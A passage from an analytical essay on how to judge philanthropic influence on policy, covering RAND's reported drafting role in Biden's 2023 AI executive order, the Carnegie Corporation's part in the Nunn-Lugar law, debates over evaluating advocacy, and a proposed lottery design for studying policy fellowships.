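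Senator Ted Cruz pursued the story in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, released through the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which contains the order's reporting rules for developers of advanced models. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had tried to minimize this work by describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's paraphrase is hostile, but even in his version RAND didn't deny contributing.

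The claim that RAND took part therefore passes its hoop tests easily. Matheny's remark is good evidence, since it came before the order was public and before anyone had criticized RAND over it. But leaders like to tell their staff that their work matters, and "informed" could describe anything from a footnote to a whole section. The written drafts would come closest to a smoking gun, but they would prove participation more than influence, because White House officials may have asked RAND to write up what they had already decided.

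Cruz also made an informal text comparison, writing that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. His footnote cites the testimony and the order as a whole, without listing any matching passages. The order gave agencies more than 100 tasks, so it probably matched many people's recommendations. If a typical AI proposal in Washington that year had a 70% chance of resembling something in the order, and the six were independent, all six would match about 12% of the time. A better test would apply the same standard to testimony from other organizations.

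The testimony came only 41 days before the order, when Alstott may already have known what the White House was planning. The order also left out licensing, which both Matheny and Alstott had promoted, so RAND evidently didn't get everything its leaders wanted.

The letter is openly partisan. It presents the order as part of a plan to censor Americans and calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although the money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But some of Cruz's requests were good. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists all five. Cruz asked RAND to describe its role, identify the people and federal grants involved, list its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023, and provide the documents it had given the government since January 2021. The full letter includes a request to name anyone at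 RAND whom another organization had paid, which would cover Horizon fellows.

With those documents, a researcher could compare RAND's drafts with the final order, though not with what the White House had written before receiving them. The public can request Biden's presidential records starting in January 2030, but some restrictions, including those on confidential advice, can last until 2037.

Linking the order to RAND's funder requires a further inference. Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates $10.5 million of this to October, the month Biden signed the order, so only about $5.5 million would have come early enough to pay for much of the work. Open Philanthropy also let Matheny decide how to spend the October gift, which is evidence that it did not control RAND's work in detail.

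### The Carnegie Corporation and Nunn-Lugar

As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons were at risk of falling into the wrong hands. That December the United States began paying to secure and dismantle them, under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had supported research on nuclear risks since 1983. In 1991 its grantees produced a report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, on how control of the weapons might break down.

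Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) says the report "in turn led to" the law. An article on the foundation's website about the program's 25th anniversary quotes someone who credits the report with giving "birth to the Nunn-Lugar idea."

Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, compared this account with memoirs, interviews and earlier histories. Open Philanthropy hosts the review and has its own interest in whether philanthropy works, but Soskis is careful about what the evidence supports. The events took about a month:

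| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| About November 13 | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw an earlier aid proposal after strong opposition |
| November 19 | Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings the researchers to meet Nunn and Lugar, and Harvard's Ashton Carter presents the report |
| November 21 | Carter repeats the briefing for a bipartisan group of 16 senators |
| November 25 | The Senate passes the new proposal, 86 to 8 |
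| December 12 | President George H. W. Bush signs it |

Carter later wrote, in a book with the Stanford researcher William Perry, that after the first briefing he stayed behind with the senators' aides to draft the bill. This is nearly conclusive evidence of Carter's involvement, and a National Defense University case study also dates the start of the drafting to that day. Both senators recalled that Carter's analysis had persuaded colleagues, and that they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

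The book also shows why researchers should check memories. Carter and Perry date the Senate vote to November 28, which was Thanksgiving.

Comparing the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal with the one that passed can't isolate the effect of the briefing, though some of the sources treat the failure as a scientific control. Nearly the same idea failed without the briefing and passed with it less than two weeks later, but other things had also changed. Lugar had joined, which gave the proposal a Republican sponsor, and the senators now presented it as national security instead of foreign aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington to ask for help, and Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.

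Carnegie's claim about the origin of the idea is the least convincing. Nunn had been worried about the weapons for months, and Carter and Perry wrote that the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan. The withdrawn proposal had included help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear weapons. The report therefore probably changed votes more than it changed the content of the bill. Soskis did not establish how much of the report went into the law, but someone could still check by comparing the two proposals with the report.

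Soskis concluded that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. This modest claim seems right, and it is much better supported than the claim that the foundations caused the law. Carnegie had spent eight years supporting experts and introducing them to senators, so they were ready when a senator needed them. Speed mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks after Bush signed the law.

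The case is unusually well documented partly because it went well. Carter and Perry both became secretary of defense, and almost everyone involved was glad to describe what they had done. People who worked on Biden's AI order have more reason to keep quiet.

### Whether standard evaluation can work

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that foundations should stop trying to evaluate advocacy the way they evaluate clinics or job training. They compared the campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Supporters of each spent years and a lot of money building coalitions and working out policies. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mostly luck.

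Teles and Schmitt gave several reasons why results are a poor guide to the quality of the work. A campaign can show no progress for years and then suddenly succeed. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Many groups work toward the same goal, and each has reason to claim credit. Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to judge organizations over many years instead of judging single projects, and to fund a range of efforts, expecting most to fail. In their view, the best evaluator resembles an intelligence analyst who knows the people involved and can tell which of them to believe.

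Professional evaluators replied on the Stanford Social Innovation Review's website. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but argued that they can still help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the article ignored a decade of work on these problems. Teles and Schmitt answered that much of this work presented judgment as science. They pointed to a planning tool that let evaluators choose freely among 43 activities and results.

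Evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation disagreed more strongly in a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They described grants to a teacher-quality group that had agreed in advance on what it would produce and how to measure the results. The measures for one report were media coverage and downloads, and the evaluators also noted that the US education secretary had cited the group's work. These facts can be verified, but they show that people noticed the reports, not that any policy changed. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles gave downloads as an example of a vanity metric.

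Teles and Schmitt are persuasive about single laws, but their alternative has a drawback for judging whether a program is neutral. An evaluator close enough to the network to judge it well probably has friends there, and outsiders can't check a verdict based on personal knowledge. A private donor may be happy to rely on such an evaluator, but the public has less reason to do so.

Their argument is also weaker for fellowships than for campaigns for a law, which happen once. A fellowship admits a new class every year, and each fellow is another observation. Researchers may never learn whether Horizon caused a particular bill, but they could learn its average effect on fellows and offices.

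### Impact for donors, neutrality for the public

Organizations often claim credit when they address supporters. Carnegie's 2012 document also covers the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate think tank with the same founder. It describes the New START arms treaty with Russia as one of the Endowment's "greatest successes in influencing nuclear policy," on the grounds that Rose Gottemoeller ran the Endowment's Moscow center before joining the Obama administration and negotiating the treaty. If a critic attributed a law to Horizon because a former fellow had worked on it, Horizon's defenders would rightly call that weak evidence.

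Horizon's case is less blatant because the strongest claim comes from an outside adviser. Founders Pledge told donors that Horizon was "one of the best bets" for supporting talent in its field and could have more impact with more money. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization." If policy would have been the same without the fellows, donors are getting much less than Founders Pledge suggests. Otherwise, people can reasonably ask what the fellows changed.

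Founders Pledge argued that technical knowledge protects against both too much and too little regulation. On this view, fellows can have a large effect on policy by making it better informed, without favoring stricter or looser rules.

In principle, this reconciles impact with neutrality of position, and researchers can test it. If it is right, bills from offices with fellows should contain fewer technical errors, such as a definition of "frontier model" that accidentally covers a spam filter. Fellows should also talk offices out of unnecessary rules about as readily as they help write useful ones. If errors fell but every change in substance went toward stricter rules, that could be because the facts favor stricter rules or because the fellows do.

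The economics course for judges shows how hard it is to separate informing people from persuading them. Its graduates could sincerely say they understood regulation better, and they probably ruled against regulators more often after the course. A supporter of the course would call those rulings better informed. Testing that claim would require a measure of how well informed judges are that doesn't depend on which side won, such as factual questions whose answers both sides accept.

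"Better-informed policy" is a much weaker defense when the question is whether a program is neutral about topics. Founders Pledge praised Horizon's focus on "the most consequential technologies," and choosing those technologies requires a judgment about priorities. Open Philanthropy (2024) had a more specific idea of impact. It expected "great impact" from the $2.5 million it gave RAND for policy training and research, and it categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

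A program's statements to donors or reporters about its influence are not good evidence of what its fellows did. Someone raising money has a reason to overstate that influence, and someone answering a reporter has a reason to understate it. Critics therefore shouldn't treat donor appeals as admissions of influence.

### A study that a fellowship could run

A program with more good applicants than places could measure its effects by filling part of each class by lottery. Suppose it has 40 places. Reviewers give 25 to the strongest applicants and identify the next 30, whom they consider about equally good. A lottery then assigns the last 15 places among those 30. The winners and losers should be alike on average, including in how much they want a government career. Linos and colleagues could not guarantee this in their study of fellows and finalists. The program would lose very little, since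 its reviewers saw little difference between these applicants.

All 30 would answer the same survey before the lottery and two years later. It would cover their jobs and their views on a fixed list of policy questions, including some that divide people who worry about catastrophic risk from people who don't. An outside researcher should hold the answers and publish the list of outcomes and the analysis plan in advance (preregistration). Otherwise, anyone with 20 outcomes to choose from could probably find one that made the program look either powerful or harmless.

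Four classes would produce 60 winners and 60 losers, which is enough to detect a large effect on careers but far too few to detect a modest change in opinion. If 90% of winners and 60% of losers had policy jobs, the gap would be about four times its standard error. But if 60% of winners and 50% of losers favored some law, a study this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

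Detecting a 10-point difference four times in five would take about 385 people in each group. Measuring opinions on a detailed scale instead of yes or no, and adjusting for each person's earlier answers, could reduce this to around 140 if people's answers are fairly stable. Horizon would still need more than nine years to reach that number with 15 lottery places a year. With TechCongress and AAAS, whose latest class had 281 fellows, it could take two or three years.

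A second lottery could measure the effect on offices. The program would choose at random which of the offices that want an AI fellow get introductions this year and which wait. Because both groups have asked for a fellow, they should be about equally interested in AI at the start. The researcher should compare all the offices offered introductions with all those that waited, including offices that were offered introductions but didn't find a fellow they liked, because dropping those would bring back the differences that the lottery removed.

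Coders would then classify each office's bills, letters and hearing questions by topic, technical accuracy, and whether they call for stricter or looser rules. They should not see names or dates, so that they can't guess which offices had fellows. The researcher should also record what the waiting offices did instead, which people now mostly guess at.

The first lottery would include only finalists, so it can't show whether the program's recruiting tilts the applicant pool. Finalists who lose may also join another fellowship, which would make the program's effect look smaller. Members of Congress may not want a lottery to decide when they get help, though programs already turn many offices away.

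Researchers could not use either lottery to attribute a particular law to a fellow. For that, fellows could, with their host's permission, keep a short weekly log of the bills they worked on and what they suggested, and deposit it with the researcher until their term ended. A log written at the time would be more reliable than an interview years later, when everyone knows which bills passed.
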